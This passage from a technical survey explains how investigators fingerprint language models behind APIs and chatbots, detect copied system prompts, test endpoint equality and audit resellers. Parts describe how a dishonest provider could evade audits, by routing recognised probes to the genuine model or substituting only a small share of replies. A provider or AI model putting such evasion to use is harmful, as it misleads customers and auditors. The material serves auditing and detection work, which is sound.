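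IRIS distinguished among 17 commercial and open models by their eight-digit strings, with 68% accuracy from one string and 98% from 32. With 45 models, accuracy was 85% from eight strings and 90% from 16. Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of answer. With eight answers, it was 45% for single digits, 61% for single numbers up to 100, 73% for 16-bit strings and 85% for eight-digit strings.

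In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a single request that asked a model to choose 294 integers between 1 and 355 by instinct. They collected 5,036 such sequences from 51 models, using prompts in Chinese, Japanese and English. Their classifier combines a network that reads 944 summary statistics, such as the frequency of each integer and each final digit, with another that reads the integers in order. Together, the networks identified the right model for 92.7% of sequences, compared with 91.3% for the statistics alone and 87.4% for the order alone. Most of the identifying information is therefore in which numbers a model prefers, and the order adds a little. With four sequences, accuracy rose to 97.1%, and the classifier confused only models from the same developer.

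Having more of the same answer helps identify a model, but requesting a longer answer may not. Meng and colleagues cut existing answers short, so each longer version contained everything in the shorter one, and their accuracy rose from 50.3% with the first 32 integers to 92.7% with all 294. Zhang and colleagues instead requested longer strings, which also changes how a model answers, and found that this did not reliably help.

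Ordinary replies still provide more evidence than one-word answers if the investigator can collect enough of them. *DistDNA* (2026) uses 20 everyday prompts with four replies to each.

| Method | Content of one answer | Candidates | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh | One word | 94 | 40 | 92.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight random digits | 45 | 16 | 90% |
| Meng and colleagues | 294 integers | 51 | 1 | 92.7% |
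| *DistDNA* | Up to 128 tokens of text | 106 | 80 | 98.1% |

Nobody has run all four methods on the same models, so the table can't be used to rank them. Meng and colleagues' 51 candidate models were also unequally common in the data. GPT-6 Luna supplied 13% of the test sequences, which makes guessing easier than if all 51 were equally common. The practical differences are clearer. Parikh's method needs no trained classifier, and anyone can check a result by reading the answers behind it. A single request for 294 integers suits a service that limits the number of messages, but a provider could easily distinguish it from ordinary use.

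### Partial substitution and evasion

A relay can save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, and IRIS has a separate test for this. It marks an answer as unusual if the claimed model would rarely give it. Let $\alpha$ be the share of unusual answers from the claimed model, $q$ the share from the substitute and $f$ the share from the endpoint. The estimated share of substituted requests is then

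$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{f-\alpha}{q-\alpha}.$$

If 5% of the claimed model's answers are unusual, 65% of the substitute's and 23% of the endpoint's, the estimate is $0.18/0.60=30\%$.

Zhang and colleagues simulated such relays by mixing real answers from 17 models. With 80 questions, the test detected the substitution 85% of the time when it affected 30% of requests, but only 30% of the time when it affected 10%. The average false-positive rate was 1.7%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs because they were too hard to distinguish. Many of those pairs were close relatives, such as two sizes of Qwen3.

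A provider could also recognise the probes and send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner argues that an investigator can defeat this by rewording the questions, but did not test it. Zhang and colleagues tested rewording on six sizes of Qwen3. A classifier trained on answers to the original request for random bits identified the size with only 50% to 75% accuracy from eight answers to reworded versions, compared with 17% for guessing. After training on each new wording, it was at least 99% accurate. Rewording therefore works, but the investigator has to collect new reference answers for every version. Even a small change in wording can change the answers considerably. In Parikh's census, diamond made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone" and 88% when the question asked for "a precious stone".

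Entirely new questions may be a better defence. Parikh identified the right model 89% to 94% of the time using different random sets of 40 everyday questions, so an investigator could keep a secret reserve of questions.

### Unlisted models, reasoning and temperature

All of these accuracy figures are for closed sets, where the model is always on the list, and Parikh did not test a rule for rejecting unlisted models. Zhang and colleagues tested one by removing a fifth of the models from the list. With the threshold set to accept 95% of answers from known models, IRIS rejected 26% of answers from unknown models when the collection had 17 models and 11% when it had 45. An unknown model is more likely to resemble a listed one when the list is longer.

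Reasoning also complicates identification, because many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this changes their answers. In the census, 22 of 25 models with optional reasoning gave more conventional answers when it was on. Bruckner switched reasoning off and excluded models that don't allow this, which removes many of the newest ones. Parikh used each model's default setting, so if a provider changes that setting, an endpoint that serves the advertised model can appear to serve a different one. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 resembled the older Kimi K2 when its reasoning was off.

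Parikh's profiles also cover only temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that moderate changes in temperature matter little, because answers from the same model at neighbouring temperatures were almost impossible to tell apart (AUC 0.58, where 0.5 is chance). But they could distinguish temperature zero from higher settings almost perfectly, since the model keeps repeating one string. Asking again at temperature zero therefore adds no new evidence.

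Even at temperature zero, answers are not perfectly stable. Bruckner asked each question three times at that setting, and the answers were identical for 90.4% of the question-language pairs when they came from one host. Across different hosts of the same model, the figure was 84.5%. An investigator also may not be able to choose the temperature. When Parikh requested temperature zero for the census, 47 of the 105 models gave answers as varied as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5.

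## Tracing chatbots that run on hidden instructions

Someone investigating a scam chatbot can't choose its temperature or read its system prompt, and asking it for a random number 30 times might alert whoever runs it. The investigator may want to know which model the scammers use, or whether the bot that wrote to one victim last week is now writing to another. The first question is about the base model, meaning the trained model itself. The second is about a deployed instance, meaning the model as one operator runs it, with a particular system prompt, sampling settings and sometimes altered weights. Two scams can share a base model, as many honest businesses do, without having anything else in common.

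White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) studied both questions in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, using only ordinary conversation.

### Naming the base model from a conversation

White and colleagues needed conversations whose source they knew, so they set up their own chatbots on six base models: two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model. They ran each model under 40 system prompts. Twenty described a manner, such as concise, cheerful or Socratic, and the other 20 were shortened or reworded versions of five of the first 20. Another copy of the Qwen model, which they call the detective, talked to every chatbot about 70 topics, such as booking a flight or persuading a friend to go hiking, producing 240,000 conversations.

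The classifier counts words and characters in the chatbot's replies and measures about 30 features of style, including sentence length and punctuation. It identified the right base model 98% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Its main error was attributing 5% of the smaller GPT-OSS model's conversations to the larger one.

The 98% figure probably overstates how well the method would work on a real scam. White and colleagues don't report testing the classifier on system prompts absent from its training data. Their prompts were also only a few sentences long, and the true model was always one of the six.

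The same kind of classifier can identify the system prompt if the investigator has examples from every candidate. With two candidate prompts, average accuracy ranged from 78% to 97% depending on the base model. With 20 candidates, it ranged from 20% to 55%, compared with 5% for guessing. The classifier could distinguish a prompt from a two-sentence summary of it almost perfectly, but it was less than 80% accurate when the alternative was a paraphrase. It also needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for each model-prompt pair, which no investigator can collect for a scammer's private instructions.

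### Linking two conversations to one chatbot

To handle unknown prompts, White and colleagues trained a neural network to detect whether two conversations came from the same chatbot. The network processes the chatbot's side of both conversations together and returns a score. They trained it on 15 system prompts and tested it on five others. In every non-matching test pair, the two chatbots had the same base model and discussed the same topic, so only the system prompt could distinguish them.

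From one pair of conversations, the method had an AUC of 0.77, meaning that it scored a matching pair higher than a non-matching one 77% of the time. Counting shared words gave an AUC of 0.59, where chance is 0.5. Combining 50 conversations from each chatbot raised the method's AUC to 0.94. The method worked nearly as well on base models absent from its training data, with an AUC of 0.75 from one pair.

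A method that ranks pairs well can still link scams unreliably, because most pairs of conversations don't match. If an investigator has 100 conversations, five from each of 20 scam bots, only 200 of the 4,950 pairs match. At the strictest threshold that White and colleagues report for single pairs, the method catches 23% of matching pairs and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so the investigator would get about 46 correct links and 47 wrong ones. Combining several conversations from each account before comparing accounts would help a good deal, but the exact benefit is uncertain. With 50 conversations, one of the paper's tables gives a catch rate of 96% at about 5% false positives, while another gives 76% at 7%.

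Short conversations are the main weakness. In tests on GPT-4.1 nano, the AUC was 0.87 with three replies from each chatbot and 0.69 with only the first. Later parts of long conversations were also harder to match than the opening. This may be because the system prompt has less effect as a conversation grows, or because the network learned from short conversations. Rewriting every reply with GPT-4o mini lowered the AUC by 0.10, but combining ten pairs brought it back to 0.94.

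White and colleagues also tried the method on real services. They collected 50 conversations with each of five airlines' assistants and removed the airline names, destinations and opening replies. The AUC was 0.87 with one comparison and 0.93 with 50. But the airlines have different rules and procedures, so the network may have matched what the assistants said about baggage or refunds as well as how they said it.

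The test closest to a scam investigation used conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. The AUC was 0.96, but it fell to 0.81 without the scripted messages that the same account had sent more than once. The labels record only which account sent the messages, so they can't show that two accounts belong to one organisation. Some of the scammers may also have been people.

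### Why a system prompt disturbs so many fingerprints

A system prompt comes before the rest of the model's input, so it can change the probability of every token in a reply. Temperature has a more limited effect because it doesn't change which token is most likely, whereas a system prompt with an instruction to use formal English can.

A system prompt can also change several traits at once. For example, "You are Ava, the airline's assistant. Answer in two friendly sentences, without lists" changes the model's name and the tone, length and layout of its answers. Sun and colleagues' classifier stayed accurate when one of these cues was missing because it could use the others, but a system prompt can remove most of them together.

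Real system prompts are usually much longer. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 prompts from 62 companies and other developers. The 155 prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. Across all the prompts, a rough automatic classifier assigned 58% of the words to tools and procedures, 12% to formatting and style, and 5% to safety. Most of the texts are unverified leaks or reconstructions.

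Even a published system prompt may be incomplete. Patsakis and colleagues compared five prompts that Anthropic had published for Claude models with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged about 3,100 words and the leaked versions about 20,200, with most of the extra text about tools. If the leaks are accurate, an investigator who collects a reference sample under the published prompt isn't reproducing what users of the Claude website get.

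A mismatch in system prompts matters even when the prompts are short. Parikh's one-word method did 6 to 16 percentage points worse when one sentence was added, and statistical equality tests can reject a model that is exactly what its provider claims because its system prompt differs. Collecting reference samples under several system prompts seems to help. It did for LLMmap and ZeroPrint in Li and colleagues' comparison, although that test also had fewer candidate models.

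### Detecting a copied system prompt

Someone who suspects that a competitor has copied their system prompt can look for the prompt's influence in the competitor's outputs. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* For each of eight kinds of task, they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase to serve as the copy, and an unrelated prompt from the same field. In medicine, for example, the original and the copy told the model to reason through exam questions, while the unrelated prompt told it to design courses for medical students.

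The owner puts the same questions to their own chatbot, to the suspect and to a model running the unrelated prompt, three times each. The owner then averages the embeddings of the replies to each question. If $\mu_k$ is the original's average for question $k$, $\mu_k^*$ the suspect's and $\mu_k^0$ the unrelated prompt's, the evidence of copying is

$$\delta_k=\cos(\mu_k,\mu_k^*)-\cos(\mu_k,\mu_k^0).$$

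If the original has a similarity of 0.94 to the suspect and 0.85 to the unrelated prompt, $\delta_k$ is 0.09. Subtracting the second similarity accounts for what any two answers to the same question have in common.

The choice of prompt explained an average of 24% of the variation in similarity within a task, from 2% for general exam questions to 43% for school mathematics. The AUC was 0.88 when the copy ran on the same model as the original and averaged 0.73 when it ran on a different model.

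Rewording the copied prompt did not hide it. Even after a complete rewrite by GPT-4o mini, the AUC stayed at 0.89 or higher in all six tasks. Adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone was much more effective at hiding the prompt on one of the two tasks where Chen and colleagues tried it.

| Text added before the copied prompt | Exam questions | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
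|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.855 | 0.978 |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 0.792 | 0.958 |
| Random padding | 0.838 | 0.771 |
| Request for a formal academic tone | 0.863 | 0.547 |

The figures are AUCs. With the formal tone, detection was little better than chance on the sentence task, where replies are short and follow a fixed structure, but it was unaffected on the exam questions, where replies contain more content. In a short reply, style may be nearly all that distinguishes one prompt from another, so changing the style removes the evidence. A longer reply can still reveal which facts and steps the prompt told the model to include. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment covered only one Claude model and 50 questions per task.

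Copied prompts were also hard to detect from short replies, even when nobody had tried to disguise the copying. When Chen and colleagues compared sentiment labels from Claude with those from GPT-4o mini, the AUC was 0.24. This is well below 0.5, which means the unrelated prompt usually looked more like the original than the copy did.

A match is weak evidence of theft even when the method works well. The test copies were paraphrases with the same task and structure, so a competitor who independently wrote a similar prompt might match too. Chen and colleagues did not test that case. They also propose calling a prompt a copy if $\delta_k$ is positive for more than half of the questions. By their reasoning, $\delta_k$ averages about zero for unrelated suspects, so this rule could wrongly flag about half of them. Their estimate that 25 questions catch more than 99.9% of copies doesn't account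 for these false positives.

*Don't Change My View* (2025) describes an earlier method, Prompt Detective, which estimates how much difference between replies to expect by chance. The investigator collects several replies to each question from a model running the known prompt and from the suspect, then compares the two groups' average embeddings. The investigator then shuffles the replies between the groups many times, repeating the comparison each time. If the real groups are less similar than nearly all the shuffled ones, the prompts probably differ. This assumes that both sides use the same base model, because a different model can also change the replies.

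### FLIPS: telling configurations of one model apart

A regulator who has found a chatbot safe needs to know whether the company is still running it the same way. Knowing the base model isn't enough, because a new system prompt or quantization (rounding the weights to save memory) can change how the model behaves. *FLIPS* therefore treats each configuration as a separate instance. It builds 237 instances from 25 open models by varying the temperature, system prompt and quantization. It also includes five versions whose makers had removed the model's refusals.

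Like IRIS, the method relies on the biases in models' random sequences. It prompts the model for 500 symbols drawn at random from two tokens, such as "car" and "sun", and converts the answer into zeros and ones. It then calculates statistics that mostly come from a standard test suite for random-number generators. For example, the sequence 0110001011 contains five ones, changes symbol at five of nine possible places, and has three runs of zeros, two of which have length one. A longer sequence from a fair coin would have about half ones and change symbol about half the time, whereas a model may repeat one symbol too often or alternate too regularly.

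These habits depend on the configuration because the model usually makes one token in a pair clearly more likely than the other. For most pairs, the two probabilities were within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of the positions. At the other positions, a small change to the model's weights or system prompt could change which token was more likely. A classifier made of decision trees learns each instance's statistics, and the method adds up its evidence over several sequences.

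The first version of the paper reported 96% accuracy when every instance was known and 90% when some were new. Both figures were wrong because of an error in the data. Some statistics can't be calculated for some sequences, and the program had filled each gap with the average for that instance, which it calculated before separating training data from test data. The filled-in values therefore revealed which instance had produced a test sequence. Without the error, the original method was only 25% accurate with eight sequences.

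After correcting the error, the researchers redesigned the method. It now identifies the right instance 60% of the time with eight sequences, 77% with 32 and 83% with 64. Guessing would be right 0.4% of the time. LLMmap, retrained on the same instances, reached at most 33%.

The method often fails to recognise new instances. When the researchers left 10% of the instances out of training, overall accuracy with 32 sequences was 66%. The method recognised only 41% of the samples from new instances as new, and 77% of its "new" labels were wrong. In 91% of the samples from new instances, the closest known instance differed in just one respect, such as the system prompt. Detection improved considerably when the database contained no instance that similar.

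The method detects some changes less reliably than others. It recognised instances 86% of the time when the system prompt encouraged harmful answers, 57% when it described the user as a conservative, and 55% when it described the user as a liberal. Rounding the weights to four bits changes them more than rounding them to eight, and was easier to detect. All the instances ran on the researchers' own computers, and the method assumes that the provider isn't trying to evade it.

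### Noise for one purpose, evidence for another

Identifying a base model and detecting a copied system prompt require opposite kinds of questions. For LLMmap, which names the base model, Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that a model answers in much the same way under any system prompt. Chen and colleagues kept the questions whose answers changed most under an unrelated prompt, which raised the AUC on new exam questions from 0.88 to 0.98. A test for a copied prompt therefore needs the variation that LLMmap is designed to ignore. To identify a deployed instance, a test should ignore only the variation between the same configuration's repeated answers to a question.

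The right answer also depends on why someone wants to identify the model. *FLIPS* tested LLMmap on models whose refusals had been removed, and LLMmap usually named the original model. That result is useful to a developer looking for unlicensed copies, but it would mislead a regulator who had approved only the original.

One set of outputs can still contain evidence about both the base model and the system prompt. When every instance was known, *FLIPS* almost always identified the base model correctly, even where it got the system prompt wrong. It named the wrong system prompt in 17% of samples, compared with 67% for a randomly chosen instance, while its errors about the base model were 1% as common as expected by chance. If an endpoint doesn't match the expected instance, an auditor can therefore compare it with the claimed model under other system prompts and quantizations. A good match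 with one of them would suggest that the provider has changed the configuration but kept the base model.

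## Testing whether two endpoints answer alike

An auditor can check a single claimed model by collecting replies from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, then testing whether the two samples could have come from the same distribution. This doesn't require a classifier or a list of candidate models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a test of this kind and tries it on 31 commercial endpoints.

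If the developer has published the weights, the auditor can run the trusted copy on their own computer. For a closed model, replies from the developer's official API can serve as the reference sample. An auditor who kept last month's replies can also use the test to check whether an endpoint has changed since then.

### A worked example with six completions

The test needs a measure of how alike two texts are, which statisticians call a kernel. Gao and colleagues line up two completions and count the positions at which they have the same token. For example, "on the mat" and "on the rug" match at two of three positions.

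Suppose an auditor asks for a continuation of "The cat slept" three times from each side.

| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| on the mat | on a chair |
| on the rug | on a sofa |
| on the mat | on a chair |

The three pairs within the reference sample match at 2, 3 and 2 positions, an average of 2.33. The average within the endpoint's sample is also 2.33. A reference completion and an endpoint completion match only at "on", so the average between the samples is 1. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines the three averages:

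$$\text{MMD}=\bar k_{PP}+\bar k_{QQ}-2\bar k_{PQ}=2.33+2.33-2\times 1=2.67,$$

where $P$ is the reference and $Q$ the endpoint. If both sides serve the same model, completions from different sides should be as alike as completions from one side, and the MMD should be close to zero. With several prompts, the test compares only completions of the same prompt.

A permutation test shows whether 2.67 is more than chance would produce. The auditor pools the six completions and recalculates the MMD for each of the 20 ways to split them into two groups of three. The original split gives 2.67, as does the same split with the groups swapped, and no other split gives more than 0.44. The p-value is the share of splits with an MMD at least as large as the observed one, so here it is 2/20, or 10%. Auditors usually reject a claim only when the p-value is below 5%, so three completions from each side are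 too few, however different they look. With four from each side, the p-value could be as low as 2/70, or 2.9%.

Counting matching positions works better with small samples than counting identical completions, because long completions rarely repeat exactly. But it considers each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. For example, if one endpoint answers "red car" or "blue bike" equally often and another answers "red bike" or "blue car" equally often, their expected MMD is zero.

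### Which changes the test detects

A test's power is the share of real differences it flags. To measure it, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia excerpts in five languages, for up to 50 tokens each. With ten completions per prompt from each side and a false-positive rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five Llama and Mistral models. Of the five tests they compared, using up to 100 completions per prompt, the one that counts matching positions needed the fewest.

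| Change, with ten completions per prompt | Power |
|---|---|
| Quantization or a watermark (median) | 77.4% |
| Rounding from 32 to 16 bits only | Much lower |
| Further training of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples | Over 50% after one pass |
| Llama 3 8B exchanged for Llama 3.1 8B | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B exchanged for Llama 3.1 8B | 75% |
| Exchange for a model from outside the Llama family | 100% |

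The exchange figures come from a harder version of the test that compares characters instead of tokens, because different models divide text into tokens differently. Further training on code also changed how Llama continued Wikipedia articles, so an auditor doesn't have to guess what a provider trained a model on.

### The audit of 31 Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested nine companies' endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. Providers commonly round weights to 16 bits, so an endpoint failed only if its output differed from that of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. They repeated each test on ten samples and required at least half of the repetitions to fail. Even at the most expensive endpoint, testing one kind of task cost less than a dollar.

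Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but the completions suggest a cause other than a change of model. When asked to continue a reference to a book, Meta's weights gave varied details, while Perplexity's endpoint gave the same publisher and year all three times. Gao and colleagues concluded that Perplexity's outputs were less varied than they should have been. A lower temperature than they had requested could have caused this.

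### The rank-based test: one reply per prompt

Gao and colleagues' test repeats each prompt, so a provider could notice the repetition and send those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. The prompts come from real conversations in WildChat, so they look like normal use.

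1. The auditor sends a prompt once to the endpoint and 100 times to a local copy of the claimed model.
2. The local copy scores all 101 replies. It ranks every possible next token by probability, notes the rank of the token that the reply actually contains, and averages the logarithms of these ranks. A reply whose tokens have the ranks 1, 1, 5 and 2 scores 0.58, and one made up entirely of top choices scores 0.
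3. The auditor works out what share of the local replies score lower than the endpoint's reply, breaking ties at random. If 30 of the 100 do, the endpoint's reply has a position of 0.30.
4. The auditor repeats this for 100 prompts and checks whether the positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint serves the claimed model, its reply is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere among the local replies. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the positions are:

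$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}.$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the positions for the $n$ prompts, sorted from smallest to largest. Four positions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a value of 0.02, while 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.87. Positions bunched near zero mean that the endpoint favors the model's top choices more than the model itself does, as it would at a lower temperature.

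The ranks come from token probabilities, so the auditor needs the claimed model's weights, which restricts the test to open models. Gao and colleagues' test needs only text from both endpoints, so it can also check a reseller of Claude or GPT against the official API.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests using 100 requests to the endpoint for each. They varied the share of requests that went to the altered model from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range.

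| Hidden change | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B rounded to 4 bits | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B rounded to 4 bits | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B rounded to 4 bits | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B rounded to 8 bits | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B rounded to 8 bits | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B rounded to 8 bits | 5% | 4% |
| System prompts that encourage harmful answers | 86–90% | 75–82% |

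Both tests should flag about 5% of endpoints serving the unaltered model, so a test with 5% power flags altered endpoints no more often than unaltered ones. The rank-based test did better on 4-bit rounding and hidden prompts, but neither test reliably detected 8-bit rounding. Both tests sent the same number of requests to the endpoint, but the rank-based test also used 10,000 locally generated replies, which required computing time but no API fees.

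A missing space caused one disagreement between the tests. On a Mistral endpoint run by Hugging Face, the MMD test reported a difference in every trial, while the rank-based test reported one in 19% of trials. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every character one place to the left. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test reported a difference in 21% of trials.

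### The case against tests that use only text

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that customers can't rely on such tests to catch a provider determined to cheat. They trained classifiers like Sun and colleagues' to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions, and accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On smaller models, the MMD test flagged the 8-bit version less than 20% of the time. Exam scores hardly helped either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and an 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

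A provider can make a substitution even harder to detect by replacing only some of the replies. When 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version of a larger model, the MMD test flagged the endpoint about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an endpoint with no substitution. This happens because replacing a share $q$ of the replies multiplies the expected MMD by $q^2$. Replacing a fifth therefore leaves only 4% of the difference that replacing them all would produce, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many replies to detect it, but the provider also gives up four fifths of the savings.

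Cai and colleagues' last objection is that an endpoint running the advertised model can also answer differently from a reference copy. They sent 100 prompts to several API services at temperature zero, and the replies never exactly matched those from their own copies of the same models. In the later conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, they call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". They argue that tests on text take many queries and miss subtle changes, and that ordinary variation in serving makes comparisons of token probabilities unreliable.

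Later results answer part of this. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 open models with one another, and both the MMD test and the rank-based test flagged all 630 pairs. The rank-based test needs only 100 requests to the endpoint. When an endpoint mixes in responses from a substitute, a different model is also easier to detect than an 8-bit version of the same model. IRIS, for instance, usually detected another model that answered 30% of requests. But Cai and colleagues' objection still holds for 8-bit rounding and for substitution that affects few requests, and the problem of honest variation applies to every test that compares text.

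### Why the same weights give different answers

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum that should equal exactly 1. Nvidia's A100 graphics chip returned 0.99999994, and its H100 returned 0.99999905. A language model performs billions of such operations for every token.

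The order of the operations depends on the chip and on two layers of software: the inference engine, which schedules requests, and the attention backend, which runs the step where the model weights the earlier tokens. It also depends on batch size, because providers process requests from several customers together and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides the work. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer at a busy time of day, even at temperature zero.

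Differences in hardware and inference software can change a model's answer. Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38% on an A100 with one engine and attention backend, and 56% on an H100 with a different engine and backend. At temperature zero, the first system therefore answers "No" and the second answers "Yes".

Wimbauer and colleagues used such traces to identify the system that runs a model. They tested 30 combinations of four engines, six attention backends and three chips, using prompts likely to magnify small differences, such as yes-or-no questions and requests to recall a rare string or repeat a sentence 100 times. At temperature zero, classifiers identified every engine, backend and chip correctly, and as few as 113 prompts were enough. At a temperature of 0.6, with 50 replies to each prompt, accuracy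 was 76% for the engine (25% by guessing), 58% for the backend (17%) and 59% for the chip (33%). The investigator must know the model and its system prompt and have run the same kinds of system beforehand, so the method is unlikely to work on the private systems of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Very small numerical changes can evidently be detected from text, so 8-bit rounding is detectable in principle. But a test sensitive enough to detect every such change would also flag honest providers whose hardware differs from the reference. Different hardware slightly changes the output distribution, so a test for exact equality will reject an honest endpoint once the sample is large enough.

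With 100 replies, the effect of hardware is small but measurable. When Zhu and colleagues compared the same models on two kinds of chip, the MMD test flagged 8% to 14% of trials and the rank-based test flagged 6% to 9%, although both were set to flag 5%. An auditor can allow for this by running the reference model on several chips and engines, and flagging an endpoint only if it differs from these reference runs by more than they differ from one another. Gao and colleagues did something similar when they accepted both full-precision and 16-bit weights.

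### Hidden prompts and tool choices

System prompts cause many more false alarms than hardware does. Wang and colleagues added system prompts to five open models, as a provider might, and compared each model with itself without the prompt. The MMD test wrongly flagged the model as different in 67% of cases, and the rank-based test did so in 53%. Five models are too few to give precise rates, but either figure is far too high for an auditor who plans to accuse a provider.

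Wang and colleagues' own test, AgentProv, compares which tools the models choose rather than the text they write. A tool is a program that a model can call, such as a calendar or an email service. In each test situation, the model gets a request and several tools that could handle it equally well, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email. The request doesn't favour any of them. AgentProv runs 20 such situations 50 times each, changing the order of the tools and keeping their descriptions about equally long. It then adds up the squared differences between the two endpoints' shares for each choice and uses a permutation test to check whether the total is too large to be due to chance.

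With added system prompts, AgentProv rejected the genuine model in only 7% of cases. A prompt that changes a model's tone or the length of its answers usually doesn't make it more likely to choose Outlook over Gmail. Like the other two tests, AgentProv also flagged all 630 pairs of different models. On nine closed OpenAI models, with the official API as the reference, it accepted each model when compared with itself and distinguished all 36 pairs.

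AgentProv takes 1,000 requests per endpoint and works only where customers can supply tools. It is designed to ignore system prompts, so it is poor at detecting one that a provider has added. The input token count can help, since a hidden prompt increases it. On commercial endpoints where AgentProv and the MMD test disagreed, token counts were consistent with hidden prompts.

### Why "different" does not mean "another model"

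When an equality test rejects an endpoint, it shows only that the replies probably don't follow the reference distribution. The provider may have substituted a cheaper model. It may also have rounded the weights, trained the model further, added a watermark or a system prompt, changed the temperature or dropped a space. Earlier turns in a long conversation can also cause a rejection if the reference sample lacks them. Customers have good reason to object to some of these changes, such as 4-bit weights sold as the full model, but only substitution replaces the model with an unrelated one.

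The size of the difference doesn't identify the cause either. Perplexity's endpoint was as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but two models can be equally far from a third without resembling each other. To show that a provider has switched models, an auditor needs to find another model that matches the replies better than the claimed one does under any plausible settings. The rejection is a reason to look for such a model or to ask the provider about its configuration.

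A pass is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the MMD test to unofficial resellers, points out that a pass covers only the samples the auditor collected, so a provider that recognises the probes can still pass.

### Proof from hardware and cryptography

Cai and colleagues propose that providers run models in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that the machine's operator can't inspect or alter. The chip signs a statement of which software and weights it has loaded, and the customer checks the signature. In their test of Llama 3 8B on an H100, this reduced output per second by 15% with one request at a time but only 3% with 64 at once, so the slowdown is modest for a busy service. The provider has to offer the protection, and the customer has to trust the chip's maker and have a way to confirm that the signed statement refers to the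 genuine weights.

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on trusted hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, in which a provider first commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each reply. The commitment is a code that reveals nothing about the weights, so developers of closed models could publish one. Customers could check the proofs on their own devices. The main obstacle is cost. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), proving a reply costs 70 to 95 times as much as running the model normally. That is too much for every reply, but it might suit occasional spot checks if the provider can't predict which replies it will have to prove. Anthropic has released the code but has no plans yet to use it in its own services, according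 to Sina's *Anthropic正开发FlashProve开源系统* (2026). A proof links a reply only to the committed weights, so a reseller's customers would still need the original developer to confirm which commitment belongs to which model.

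## Two audits of resold and routed models

Few providers offer hardware or cryptographic proof of what they run, so outside auditors usually have to rely on outputs alone. Two audits of live services that did so reached very different results. At three unofficial resellers, 11 of 24 endpoints seemed to serve a model other than the one claimed, compared with four of 96 on the marketplace OpenRouter. Only one of these 15 cases, on OpenRouter, has enough further evidence to name the substitute with confidence.

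### Shadow APIs in research papers

The first audit, *Real Money, Fake Models*, covers what its researchers call shadow APIs. These relays sell access to models such as GPT-5 in regions the models' developers don't serve. They use their own credentials and don't disclose where they send customers' requests. OpenRouter discloses its routes, so it doesn't count as a shadow API.

The researchers found these services through published code. They started with 2,113 papers with released code from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 92 called a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, noted any new shadow APIs there, and repeated the search until they found no more. In total, they found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Many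 of these papers' authors worked in places such as China, where developers restrict access to some models.

Anonymous operators ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 have since closed. The search could find only services that researchers name in public code, so the 17 may not represent the whole market.

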